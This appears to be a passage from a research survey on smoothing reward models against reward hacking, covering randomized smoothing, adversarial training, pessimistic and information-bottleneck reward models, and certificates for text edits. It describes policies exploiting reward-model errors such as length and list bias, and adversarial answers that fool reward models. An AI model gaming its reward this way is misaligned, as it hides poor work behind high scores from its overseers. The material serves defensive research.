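Adversarial training is another way to flatten a score. The network is trained on inputs altered to cause the largest error, so it learns to respond less to such changes. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, compared adversarial training with averaging. They started from a gray image and adjusted its pixels directly, without a generator, to match a caption.

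With ordinary CLIP this mostly produced noise, but averaging over 32 altered views at each step produced pictures with recognizable content. Adversarially trained versions of CLIP produced recognizable content even without averaging. With averaging, their pictures were clearly better than ordinary CLIP's and had much less fine-grained noise. This comparison was made by eye, but a related experiment has quantitative results.

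In that experiment Croce and colleagues tried to reconstruct 100 photographs from a model's internal representation of them. They again started from gray and maximized similarity to the original photograph as the model measured it. Reconstructions from ordinary CLIP scored 0.99 out of 1 on CLIP's own measure, but only 0.07 on that of DINO, a separately trained image model. Reconstructions from adversarially trained versions of CLIP scored 1.00 on their own measure and 0.43 or 0.49 on DINO's, depending on the training method. Optimizing against the flatter, adversarially trained models therefore produced pictures that were also much closer to the originals by another model's measure.

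The same researchers provide some of the best evidence that errors in scores of this kind are narrow. They had models judge which of two pictures is more similar to a third, and compared the answers with human judgments. One ordinary CLIP model agreed with people 87.2 percent of the time. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4 brightness levels out of 255, agreement fell to zero. After adversarial training, the model agreed with people 92.3 percent of the time without an attack and 81.9 percent under one. Flattening made this score more accurate and harder to fool, although it made the models less accurate at classifying objects.

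Unlike averaging, however, adversarial training requires access to the scorer's weights and another round of training.

### Climbing the score of a smoothed classifier

The *FuseDream* experiments used changes of color and position, which no Gaussian certificate covers. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) used standard Gaussian smoothing and examined what happens when an optimizer increases a smoothed score far beyond the range of any proof.

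They took a photograph and a target class, such as a breed of dog, and changed the photograph over 300 steps to raise the classifier's score for that class. An ordinary network produced a grainy version of the original. A smoothed network with σ = 0.5 produced pictures with recognizable features of the target class. Raising the smoothed network's score also turned random blurs with roughly the right colors for a class into recognizable objects. The results often lacked overall coherence. For example, one picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

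With pixel values between 0 and 1, the optimizer could move each picture a distance of up to 40, or 80 noise levels, whereas certified radii for such classifiers are around two. At that distance the upper bound on the smoothed score is practically 1, so the certificate doesn't rule out any result. The improvement in the pictures must come from the shape of the smoothed score along the optimizer's path.

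At a noise level of σ = 0.25, the optimizer tended to produce images with features of the target class scattered around them, while at σ = 1 it tended to produce a single complete object. This fits the idea that noise removes detail below a certain width, so only larger structures can raise the score.

Kaur and colleagues used 20 noisy copies per step, and using more made little difference. Even one copy per step gave pictures only slightly less developed. Because each step uses fresh noise, the averaging happens over the whole climb, and the optimizer still follows the smoothed score on the whole. Crowson and colleagues justified averaging as a way to make individual steps steadier, but the results with one copy suggest that this matters less than the change in the score being climbed.

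The comparison is imperfect evidence for smoothing a finished reward model, because only the smoothed classifier's network was trained on noisy images. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the training rather than the averaging. The CLIP experiments are more direct evidence because they averaged the scores of an unchanged model.

### Why a flatter score points toward real objects

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation for these recognizable pictures. Plausible images are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels. One can think of them as a thin curved surface in a space with one dimension per pixel value. A small change can move a picture along the surface to another plausible picture, or off the surface, which looks like added static.

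The gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest, has a part along the surface and a part off it. Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for very small Gaussian noise, the off-surface share of the gradient's squared length equals the off-surface share of the score's sensitivity to noise. If static barely affects the score, the gradient must point toward other plausible pictures, and an optimizer that follows it will change the dog's ears and muzzle rather than the static.

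They also suggested why training for robustness has this effect, even though it penalizes sensitivity in every direction alike. A classifier has to respond to changes along the surface to tell cats from dogs, so it loses accuracy if it becomes less sensitive there, but not if it becomes less sensitive to static. The penalty should therefore reduce sensitivity off the surface first. They did not prove this step in general, but their experiments on small color images agreed with it for several kinds of training, including one based on randomized smoothing.

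Classifiers given weak robustness training were accurate, but their gradients looked like noise. With moderate training, the classifiers were accurate and their gradients resembled real features of the images. With excessive training, they also became insensitive to changes along the surface, and both their accuracy and the quality of their gradients fell.

Averaging a finished reward model's score over Gaussian noise blurs the score equally in all directions, with no training to distinguish useful directions from useless ones. This preserves real quality better than errors only if real quality varies more slowly than the errors do. Too much noise should cause the same kind of damage as excessive robustness training.

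### Smoothing a protein model before searching it

Protein designers face a similar problem. They train a model on laboratory measurements of how well proteins do some job, such as glowing green, and then search for amino acid sequences with a higher predicted value. They call this value fitness, and the map from sequences to fitness a landscape. A landscape learned from few measurements has many false peaks.

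Kirjner, Samusevich and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Protein Optimization with Smoothed Fitness Landscapes*, smoothed the landscape before searching it. They did not average over noise. They trained a first model on the measured proteins, generated many mutated versions of these, and used the model to estimate the fitness of each mutant. Next they linked each protein to its nearest neighbors by edit distance, the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Finally they replaced the fitness values Y with new values Ŷ that minimize

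‖Y − Ŷ‖² + γ · (sum of squared differences between linked proteins)

and trained a second model on the new values. The constant γ sets the amount of smoothing. At γ = 1, two proteins with values 0 and 10 that are linked only to each other would get the new values 3.3 and 6.7. Since edit distance also applies to sentences, this is a kind of smoothing that does not require adding numbers to a text.

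In the hardest task with green fluorescent protein, the search began with 2,426 poorly performing proteins, all at least seven mutations away from the best ones. Fitness ran from 0 for the worst known protein to 1 for the best. A search method guided by the model's gradients reached 0.0 on the original landscape and 0.74 on the smoothed one. Two other methods improved with smoothing, from 0.18 to 0.57 and from 0.18 to 0.39. Three more stayed at or near zero on both landscapes, so smoothing helped only some optimizers.

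Kirjner and colleagues acknowledge that real fitness landscapes are not smooth, since a single mutation can change a protein's function dramatically. With smoothing, their model fit its training data less well but predicted the fitness of unseen proteins better. A smoothed reward can therefore be wrong in detail and still be more useful to optimize. Too much smoothing worsened the results for a second protein, a virus shell used to deliver genes, and the researchers called the choice of the smoothing parameter γ their method's biggest limitation.

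A neural network trained on all the available measurements scored the proposed proteins, which nobody made in a laboratory for this test. The gold reward model played a similar role for Gao and colleagues. The scoring network had the same design as the model that guided the search, so the two may share some errors.

### Using the lowest nearby score instead of the average

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) reports the most detailed test of a flattened reward in training. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Several methods train such a model by passing the reward model's gradient back through it, so that every update pushes the pictures in the direction that raises the score fastest. An attacker uses a classifier's gradient in the same way, but to change one picture rather than the model that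 generates pictures.

Kim and Sim took from randomized smoothing the idea of making a finished model more robust without retraining it. But they replaced the average with the lowest score within a distance ρ of the picture. Finding the true minimum would take a long search, so they take one step of length ρ straight downhill and use the score there:

lowest nearby score ≈ r( x − ρ ∇r(x)/‖∇r(x)‖ )

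Here ∇r(x) is the gradient of the reward, and its norm ‖∇r(x)‖ measures how steep the reward is at x. The method needs one extra gradient calculation instead of many noisy copies.

For small perturbations of a smooth reward, standard approximations show how the two kinds of flattening differ:

average: r(x) + (σ²/2) · (sum of the second derivatives of r)
lowest nearby score: r(x) − ρ · ‖∇r(x)‖

The average lowers peaks and raises valleys because its effect depends on the reward's second derivatives, which measure how sharply the reward curves. It does not change the reward on a steady slope. The minimum penalizes steepness, so it is related to the gradient regularization that other researchers have applied to language models.

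Averaging and taking the minimum also treat isolated errors differently. In the earlier example, the reward was 10 points too high on an interval of width 0.02. Averaging with σ = 0.1 left an error of 0.8 points at the interval's center, while the true minimum within a distance of 0.1 would leave none. If the reward were instead 10 points too low on that interval, the average at its center would be 0.8 points too low, but the minimum would be the full 10 points too low there and at every point within 0.1 of the interval. Taking the minimum therefore handles false peaks better than averaging does, but false dips worse. The one-step version also fails on a flat-topped peak, because the gradient there is zero and gives no downhill direction.

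Before testing the method in training, Kim and Sim checked whether sharper rewards go together with worse pictures. They defined sharpness as the average drop from a picture's score to the lowest score nearby. They then trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the reward model HPSv2 and tracked sharpness during training. They used two other reward models, PickScore and ImageReward, as proxies for human preference. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, so pictures got worse by these measures as the reward around them got sharper. However, sharpness and these scores both change during training, so they could be correlated without one causing the other.

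Their training experiments are better evidence, because they changed the sharpness deliberately. The full method perturbs the generator's weights as well as the picture. At each update, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, makes a picture with the shifted weights, shifts that picture slightly to lower the reward further, and uses the resulting gradient to train the original weights. The weight perturbation comes from sharpness-aware minimization, an established technique for finding solutions that still work when a network's weights change slightly.

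The largest gains came with AlignProp, an existing training method. On prompts from the HPSv2 test set, the untrained generator had an ImageReward score of −0.069. AlignProp alone raised it to only 0.032, while AlignProp with flattening reached 0.528. Flattening also raised the score from HPSv2.1, which belongs to the family of reward models used in training, from 24.93 to 32.02. So flattening helped the optimizer increase the original reward, as averaging did in the dog-to-cat example. Part of the gain may therefore come from improving a training run that was making little progress, and not from preventing reward hacking.

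Results for other methods support that caution. ReFL, another training method, had an ImageReward score of 0.794 on the same prompts without flattening, well above AlignProp's score with flattening. On a second set of prompts, flattening raised ReFL's score from 0.536 to 0.671. On Stable Diffusion 3, a newer generator, it raised ReFL's score on the HPSv2 prompts only from 1.151 to 1.168. Flattening raised the score each time, but by much less where training already worked well.

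Kim and Sim also tested the two perturbations separately. With AlignProp, perturbing only the pictures gave an ImageReward score of 0.453, perturbing only the weights gave 0.511, and doing both gave 0.528. Perturbing the weights alone therefore gave most of the benefit. Weight perturbation also changes the pictures, but only in ways the generator can produce, so it may test more relevant changes than shifting individual pixels does. It is less like randomized smoothing, which adds noise directly to the input.

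Kim and Sim evaluated the method mainly with other reward models, which may share errors with HPSv2. Seventeen people also compared pictures, and their judgments supported the method, but Kim and Sim describe this study as too small for definite conclusions. They did not test Gaussian averaging, which they suggest might make the reward more robust than the one-step minimum they chose for efficiency. They leave its use with methods such as PPO to future work. Those methods evaluate the reward separately, so they allow more kinds of smoothing.

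## The view that a policy exploits errors smoothing cannot remove

Averaging worked in the image and protein experiments because many of the errors were narrower than the real differences in quality. Skeptics expect the errors in language reward models to be wider than those differences. If a reward model overrates long or confident answers, it does so for almost every prompt, and a small change to a long answer leaves it long. The smoothed score is then still wrong, even though it is certified as stable, and a policy trained on it will learn to write long, confident answers.

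This case is also an inference. It rests on research into the errors of reward models, most of which does not discuss randomized smoothing.

### A broad error can outlast a narrow truth

Suppose that two numbers describe an answer, so that each answer is a point on a plane, and that the reward model's scores form two bumps far apart. One bump is correct: the answers near its center really are good, and the score there reaches 1. The other is false: the answers are worthless, but the score reaches 0.6. Each bump has the shape

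height · e^(−distance²/(2s²))

where s is its width. The correct bump has a width of 1 and the false one a width of 3. An optimizer that finds the highest score will choose a good answer.

Averaging over Gaussian noise makes each bump lower and wider. In d dimensions, it multiplies the height by

(s² / (s² + σ²))^(d/2)

With d = 2 and σ = 1, the correct bump keeps half its height and the false one keeps nine tenths.

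| Noise level σ | Height of the correct bump | Height of the false bump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

Above a noise level of about 0.9, a worthless answer gets the highest smoothed score, so smoothing creates a failure that the original reward did not have. The certificate holds for both bumps, but its guarantee is slightly stronger for the false one. At σ = 1, moving half a noise level from the center of the false bump cannot bring the smoothed score below 0.34, while the same move from the center of the correct bump cannot bring it below 0.31.

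Other ways of flattening the reward also score the false center higher than the correct one. At σ = 1, the median of the noisy scores is 0.50 at the correct center and 0.56 at the false one. The lowest score within a distance of 1.1 is 0.55 for the correct center and 0.56 for the false one.

The reversal happens at lower noise levels in higher dimensions. With the same heights and widths, it happens at a noise level of 0.35 in ten dimensions and 0.11 in a hundred. This result depends on the correct bump being narrow in every direction, and a real one may be narrow in only a few.

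If the correct bump were the wide one, the same noise would help.

### Length, lists and copied text

Rewarding length is the best-known broad error. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points per word to an otherwise correct score. A 200-word answer then scores 1 point more than an equally good 100-word answer. Noise that adds as many words as it removes leaves this gap unchanged on average, because the added score is proportional to length. Noise that deletes a tenth of the words at random reduces the gap only to 0.9 points.

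Fu and colleagues cite earlier research in which length accounted for much of the apparent improvement from training on human preferences. In their own experiments, ordinary PPO more than doubled the average length of answers. They also tried ODIN, which trains one output of the reward model to capture length and another to capture quality, then uses only the quality output. With ODIN, answers became four times as long as the starting model's, so even a defense designed to remove length bias failed in that setting.

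*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), a study of ensembles, provides the most detailed evidence of broad errors. The researchers pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times, which produced 25 reward models of each size for each task. The 25 were almost equally accurate on familiar data but often disagreed on new answers. Two reward models from different pretraining runs chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time.

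Averaging five reward models removed some of these individual errors. In one summarization test, best-of-n selection with a single large reward model beat the starting policy 85.3 percent of the time, as scored by an even larger reward model. Using an ensemble of five reward models with different pretraining raised this to 90 percent.

But every member of the ensemble also shared some errors. In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After the policy was trained on the ensemble's average score, about half of its answers contained them. In the summarization task, summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the original text. When the reward measured factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they contained less that could be wrong.

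Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy's answers far from the preference data, into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same mistaken way. They suspect that Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times and switches off random parts each time, has the same weakness. This method resembles smoothing with the noise inside the network.

The errors in this study were broad, because changing a few words does not turn a list into a paragraph or halve the length of a summary. The fact that several reward models share an error does not by itself show that the error is broad, since narrow adversarial examples can also transfer between models.

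### More samples do not correct a shared bias

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, studied policies optimized on the average score of n reward models. They assumed that the models are independent draws from some distribution, such as repeated training runs, and that their scores are bounded. They proved that as n grows, the true reward of such a policy approaches that of a policy optimized on the distribution's mean, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√n. A large ensemble therefore gives nearly ideal results if the mean equals the true reward, but it reproduces any bias in the mean more exactly than a small ensemble does.

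The same reasoning applies to noisy copies of an answer. Scoring more copies brings the policy closer to one trained on the exact smoothed reward g, but does not bring g closer to the true reward.

In the formula for the damage, the error enters as e^(error/τ) divided by the average of that quantity, where τ is the strength of the KL penalty. If the reward model overrates every answer to a prompt by the same amount, the error cancels. Harm comes from errors that differ between answers, such as a bonus for length. Smoothing removes these differences only between answers close enough for the noise to mix their scores.

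### Rare but enormous errors

Another possible error is a score that is almost always reasonable but very occasionally enormous. A distribution of scores X is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

e^(ax) · P(X > x) → ∞ for every a > 0

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty gives no protection when the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, because some policies then have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

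Such a policy almost always answers as the reference policy does, but it raises the chance of a score above some huge threshold T to c/T. This adds at least about c to the average score, and the KL divergence is roughly

(c/T) · ln( (c/T) / P(X > T) )

With c = 10 and a threshold of one million, the divergence is about 0.0003 if the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, which is heavy-tailed. If the chance is e^(−x), which is not heavy-tailed, the divergence is about 10, as much as picking the best of sixty thousand answers. When the enormous scores are errors, the policy with the tiny divergence has a very high average score but is no better than the reference policy. This outcome is called "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure loses its value once people make it a target.

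Averaging would usually leave such a tail heavy. Kwa and colleagues note that when a sum of heavy-tailed draws is large, a single extreme draw is the likely cause. The probability that the mean of k independent draws exceeds x is therefore about k · P(X > kx), the chance that one of them exceeds kx. With the 1/x³ tail and 100 draws, an extreme average is about 10,000 times rarer than an equally extreme single score. But its probability still falls only as 1/x³, and the divergence in the example rises only from 0.0003 to 0.0004.

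Noisy copies of one answer are not independent, so averaging their scores can be less effective. If an enormous error is broad, every copy has it and averaging removes none of it. If each error is a spike that covers 8 percent of the copies, averaging multiplies every spike by 0.08, which rescales the tail without changing its shape. Averaging makes the tail light only if taller spikes are narrow enough that height times coverage stays below some limit. Reward models might have this property, but smoothing does not guarantee it.

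Taking the median and bounding the reward, both discussed earlier, work better. The median ignores any spike that covers fewer than half of the copies, and a reward with a maximum has no heavy tail. The certificate for the mean already requires bounded scores, so a developer who meets that condition has ruled out this failure before adding any noise. Bounding has a drawback if real outcomes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses if its developers clipped its rewards.

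Current reward models do not seem to have this problem. Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones on random text and 16,000 chatbot answers, and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched directly for text with extreme scores. A policy that produced the best text they found 1 percent of the time would gain less than 0.03 points on average, at a KL divergence of more than 13. A stronger search might find worse cases.

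Light-tailed errors alone do not make optimization safe. Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the KL penalty keeps raising true quality if errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality. But Gao and colleagues saw quality fall in their experiments, and Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors were not independent of quality.

In one example, the reward model's error averages zero at every level of quality. Quality has a standard deviation of 1. Errors have a standard deviation of 2 for answers of middling quality and are zero for all other answers. Since large errors are more common than outstanding quality, the highest scores go almost entirely to middling answers. A policy that selects hard enough for high scores therefore ends up with middling answers, even though the reward model has no overall bias.

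### Teaching the reward model about its failures

If the errors that matter are broad, the obvious remedy is to correct the reward model's scores. Adversarial training does this by finding answers that the reward model overrates and adding them to its training data.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to produce such answers. Its reward was the target reward model's score minus about ten times another reward model's score. The target also had to score the answer higher than a typical answer to the same prompt. The method therefore searches for answers on which the two models strongly disagree, and assumes that the target is wrong.

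Human judges confirmed that assumption for most of the answers. They rated the attacks successful 100 percent of the time against a leading reward model with 27 billion parameters, 83 percent against one with 70 billion, and 79 percent against one with 340 billion. The smallest model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to answers without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly or not at all between the models, so ensembles might catch many of them, but smoothing over small edits probably would not catch them, since changing a few words in an unpunctuated answer still leaves it without punctuation.

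To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each of these answers with an ordinary answer, labeled the ordinary answer as better, and retrained the model from scratch. They added about 1,000 pairs per round, and after two rounds their attack no longer worked. With the repaired reward model, policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with an unrepaired one. The best policy was only slightly better, and the process took three times the computation. Adding more pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar.

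The main limitation is that the search depends on disagreement, so it misses errors that both reward models share. For example, it would not find a preference for lists if both models had it. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) avoids this by using only the reward model being improved. The method starts with a policy trained to write bad answers. At each step it takes the policy's most likely next words and favors the one that the reward model scores highest, which produces bad answers with high scores. It also does the reverse, steering a good policy toward low scores.

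They did this for 5 percent of the training pairs, kept the variants that reversed the reward model's ranking, and retrained the model on them with the correct labels. The retrained reward models were on average less sensitive to added verbiage, repetition, capital letters and misspellings, and about as accurate on ordinary answers. No person checks the labels, so the method relies on the bad policy's answers actually being bad. Pathmanathan and Huang do not present it as a universal solution and suggest using it alongside other defenses.

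### Low scores for whatever optimization finds

A pessimistic reward model gives an answer a high score only if the preference data support it. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it to minimize

(score of its own best-of-n answers − score of a reference policy's answers) + β · (loss on the human comparisons)

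The part in parentheses lowers the scores of the answers that optimization would select. The loss prevents the reward model from giving every such answer a low score, because the model must still predict the annotators' choices. The constant β sets the balance between the two.

The method was tested on summarization with a 1-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often, after PPO training, another language model rated the policy's summary above one written by a person.

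| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the KL penalty, training produced a good policy when it used pessimism and a useless one when it didn't. The good policy moved very far from the reference policy, to a KL divergence of 114, without obvious reward hacking. But its win rate was barely higher than that of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, so in this test pessimism worked more as a replacement for the penalty than as an improvement on it.

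Xu and colleagues also proved that best-of-n selection with the pessimistic reward does nearly as well as any other best-of-n policy that the data cover. The proof assumes that some reward model of the type they train matches the true reward exactly. Pessimism also cannot correct annotators' biases. If annotators consistently preferred longer answers to equally good short ones, the loss would keep that preference in the reward model.

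### Discarding what does not predict preference

A reward model can also learn to ignore irrelevant features. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model called InfoRM with an information bottleneck, a method that compresses an input while keeping what is useful for a prediction. InfoRM turns each answer into a short list of numbers, adds Gaussian noise to them and computes the score from the result. Training rewards correct predictions of the annotators' choices and penalizes the amount of information the noisy numbers carry about the answer. Details that don't help with the prediction only increase the penalty, so the network learns to drop them.

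This is related to randomized smoothing, but the network learns how much noise to add to each number and learns its scores with the noise present. It can therefore preserve useful features and obscure the rest with noise. Randomized smoothing of a finished reward model applies the same noise to everything.

On four existing tests with unfamiliar data, InfoRM was 0.4 to 6 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary reward model for each of four language models. On familiar data, the two were about equally accurate. In one comparison of trained policies, GPT-4 rated the InfoRM policy's answers better than the ordinary policy's 58.5 percent of the time and worse 13.9 percent of the time, and the rest were ties. On prompts that tested harmlessness, some reward hacking remained late in training.

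Miao and colleagues found that answers GPT-4 identified as hacked lay far from ordinary ones in InfoRM's compressed representation. Penalizing this distance during policy training suppressed most of the remaining hacking. The penalty applies to answers far from familiar ones, where a smoothing certificate guarantees little. But the bottleneck misses the same kind of error as pessimism, because InfoRM's training favors keeping information about length if length predicts the annotators' choices.

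### Limiting how much a high score is worth

Reward shaping leaves the reward model alone and transforms its scores before training. Fu and colleagues recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off:

shaped reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(reference answer)))

This is the Bradley-Terry probability that the policy's answer beats an answer from the reference policy. Early in training, the two answers score about the same, and the curve is steepest there. Once the policy's answer is 5 points ahead, the shaped reward is already 0.993, so raising the score further adds almost nothing to the reward.

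In the experiment where ordinary PPO reduced the win rate to 0.1 percent, the shaped reward raised it to 70.8 percent. Clipping scores instead to within one standard deviation of their running average gave a win rate of zero, perhaps because the limits could rise along with the scores. Shaping made less difference with one of the four language models that Fu and colleagues tried. It mainly kept the policy good for longer, and did little to improve the best policy reached at any point in training.

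Shaping doesn't correct errors either. A higher original score always gives a higher shaped reward, so best-of-n would pick the same answer with or without shaping. The overrated long answer still ranks first, but the policy has less to gain by making it even longer.

### Combining these methods with smoothing

Supporters of smoothing can reply that none of these methods comes with a certificate. Xu and colleagues' guarantee depends on the coverage of the data, which developers can rarely check. The evidence for the other methods comes mainly from tests with particular attacks, policies and judges, as it did for the image defenses that later failed.

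Developers can combine smoothing with these other defenses. They can average the shaped reward over noisy copies of the policy's answer and apply the certificate for scores directly, as with any Bradley-Terry probability. Adversarial training, pessimism and the information bottleneck all produce an ordinary reward model, which developers can also smooth.

The two-bump example shows how smoothing and retraining could complement each other. Without any defense, a false spike with a height of 2 and a width of 0.1, far from both bumps, would have the highest score. Smoothing with σ = 1 would reduce the spike to 0.02, but the false bump would then score highest, at 0.54 compared with 0.50 for the correct answer. If retraining halved the height of the false bump but missed the spike, the spike would still score highest without smoothing. With both methods, the false bump would fall to 0.27 and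 the spike would stay at 0.02, so the correct answer would score highest, at 0.50.

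## Whether noise can be defined for text without destroying its meaning

Gaussian smoothing needs numerical inputs, but a chatbot's answer is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Smoothing a reward model for text therefore requires a different kind of noise. The noise must make similar answers hard to tell apart, because the certificate depends on that, but it must also leave enough of each answer for the reward model to score. Researchers have tried altering the numbers that represent each word, and hiding, replacing or deleting words. Another option is to reword the whole text.

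### Why Gaussian noise suits pictures and not words

A pixel value can change from 0.50 to 0.53 without spoiling the picture, because nearby numbers represent similar shades. Computers also store tokens as numbers, but these are only positions in a vocabulary list. Adding 0.3 to token number 4,012 doesn't produce a token, and adding 1 produces a token that may be unrelated to the original.

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) points out that length causes another problem. Euclidean distance compares two sequences position by position, so it is undefined for sequences of different lengths. Even when the lengths match, a shift of one place can make two nearly identical sequences look completely different.

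### Noise on embeddings

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. If one adds Gaussian noise to these numbers, Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies without modification. The certificate covers every change to the embeddings up to a certain Euclidean length.

Real texts, however, are isolated points in this space. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each position in a text can hold only 50,000 of the infinitely many possible embeddings. If the certified radius is smaller than the distance from each token to its nearest neighbor, the original is the only text of its length inside the radius, and the certificate doesn't cover any other answer a policy could write.

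A larger radius covers some replaced words but works poorly for insertions. Suppose the embeddings of any two different words are 1 apart. Replacing ten words moves the text by √10, or about 3.2. Inserting one word at the start of a 100-word answer changes the word in nearly every position, which moves the text by about 10.

Text-CRS combines noise on embeddings with reordering of words. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) concludes that for texts longer than two words, the certificates from Text-CRS do not cover all possible single edits. Embedding noise may still be useful without a certificate, for example to check during training whether an answer reliably scores above the average for its prompt.

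### Hiding and replacing words

Masking replaces a random share of the words with a blank marker. If an attacker replaces one word and the defense hides 90 percent of all words, the blanks cover the changed word nine times in ten. The original and altered texts then look identical, so the change can shift the vote by at most a tenth. The certificate holds for a limited number of replaced words, whatever the replacements are, but it does not hold if the attacker inserts even one word.

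A text that is mostly blanks is also hard to judge. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses synonyms instead of blanks. A language model first ranks the words by importance and discards all but a fixed number. The method then replaces random words with synonyms, groups the resulting texts by meaning and keeps the largest group. ChatGPT-3.5 responds to each text in that group, and the method outputs the most common response.

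The average certified radius was 1.58 replaced words for judging the sentiment of short texts (compared with 1.24 for plain masking), 3.51 for sorting news by topic (2.78) and 1.16 for school math problems (0.80).

These radii are less reliable than they appear. They apply to the shortened text, and changing one word of the original could change which words the language model keeps. The proof also assumes that two texts that differ only in hidden words become identical once the method fills the blanks. That would be true if the filling depended only on the visible words, but it draws on synonyms of the hidden words, and "thoughtful" and "polite" have different synonyms. The bound also includes a factor between 0 and 1 for how stable the predictions are under this filling. A lower factor gives a larger radius, so an estimate that is too low would make the certified radius too large.

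Some earlier methods certified robustness only to synonym swaps, which mostly produce real sentences with similar meanings. But a policy can change text in many other ways, and even a synonym swap can affect a model's output. In an example from *CluCERT*, changing "thoughtful" to "polite" in a sentence about an airline's response to delays reversed a language model's judgment of the sentence's sentiment.

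### Deleting words at random

Random deletion can handle insertions. The method in *RS-Del* deletes each element of a sequence with probability p, closes the gaps and classifies the remaining fragment. Although the noise consists only of deletions, the certificate also covers insertions and substitutions. The researchers developed the method to detect malware, where attackers can insert bytes as well as change them, and most of them adapted it to text in *CERT-ED*.

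The longest common subsequence of two sentences is the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. For "The bridge is safe to cross" and "The old bridge is safe to use", it is "the bridge is safe to". Turning the first sentence into the second takes two edits: inserting "old" and replacing "cross" with "use".

Suppose we delete each word in both sentences with probability 0.9. We make one random decision for each shared word and apply it to both sentences, and we make one joint decision for "cross" and "use". Each word is still deleted with probability 0.9, independently of the other words in its sentence, so the probability of every fragment is unchanged. With probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, "old", "cross" and "use" are all deleted, and the two sentences leave the same fragment, which must get the same score. The scores can differ only in the remaining 19 percent of cases,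 so if scores lie between 0 and 1, the two smoothed rewards differ by at most 0.19.

The same argument works for any two texts x and y that are k edits apart:

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ 1 − p^k

Huang and colleagues considered the Neyman-Pearson approach behind the Gaussian proof intractable for edits, so they based their proof on the common subsequence. They also derived a separate limit for each kind of edit. For example, if an answer has a smoothed reward of 0.6 and p is 0.9, inserting one word can raise it to at most 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.64.

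For a vote in which the winner has share p_A and the runner-up p_B, the certified radius in edits is

R = ln(1 − (p_A − p_B)/2) / ln p

rounded down. With p = 0.9, a vote of 80 percent to 20 percent gives a radius of 3, and a unanimous vote gives 6. Six is the most that any classifier can achieve at this deletion rate. The maximum rises to 13 at 95 percent deletion and 68 at 99 percent. A better proof would not raise these limits. A classifier could choose A for every fragment of the original text and B for every fragment that contains a replacement word, and at p = 0.9 seven replaced words would then reverse the vote.

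Huang and colleagues trained their classifiers on fragments of text because smoothing generally works poorly with conventionally trained classifiers. A developer would therefore probably have to retrain a reward model before smoothing it this way.

### What AdaptDel certifies

A single deletion rate does not suit texts of every length. At 90 percent, a 1,000-word email keeps about 100 words, which may be more than a spam filter needs, while a three-word answer disappears completely 73 percent of the time. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate rise with length. In their main tests it was

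deletion rate = max(0.9, 1 − m/n)

where n is the number of words in the text and m is the average number to keep. They set m to 23 for emails and film reviews, so the 1,000-word email would lose 97.7 percent of its words. Short texts still lose 90 percent, because a much lower rate could leave them with a certified radius of zero. A second version, AdaptDel+, divides texts into groups by length. For each group it searches the training data for the number of kept words that gives the largest radius at an acceptable accuracy.

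A variable deletion rate complicates the proof. Inserting a word changes the rate for all the other words, so the proof can no longer use the same random deletions for both texts. Huang and colleagues instead group the fragments by length and calculate the most damaging way the winning votes could be spread across the groups.

The tests of the method covered four tasks and used RoBERTa, a small language model. The table gives accuracy on unaltered texts, followed by the average certified radius in word edits. Misclassified texts count as having a radius of zero. Certifying each text took 5,000 runs of the classifier.

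| Task and average length | No smoothing | Fixed 90% deletion | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars in Yelp reviews, 134 words | 69.3% | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| Sentiment of IMDB film reviews, 231 words | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
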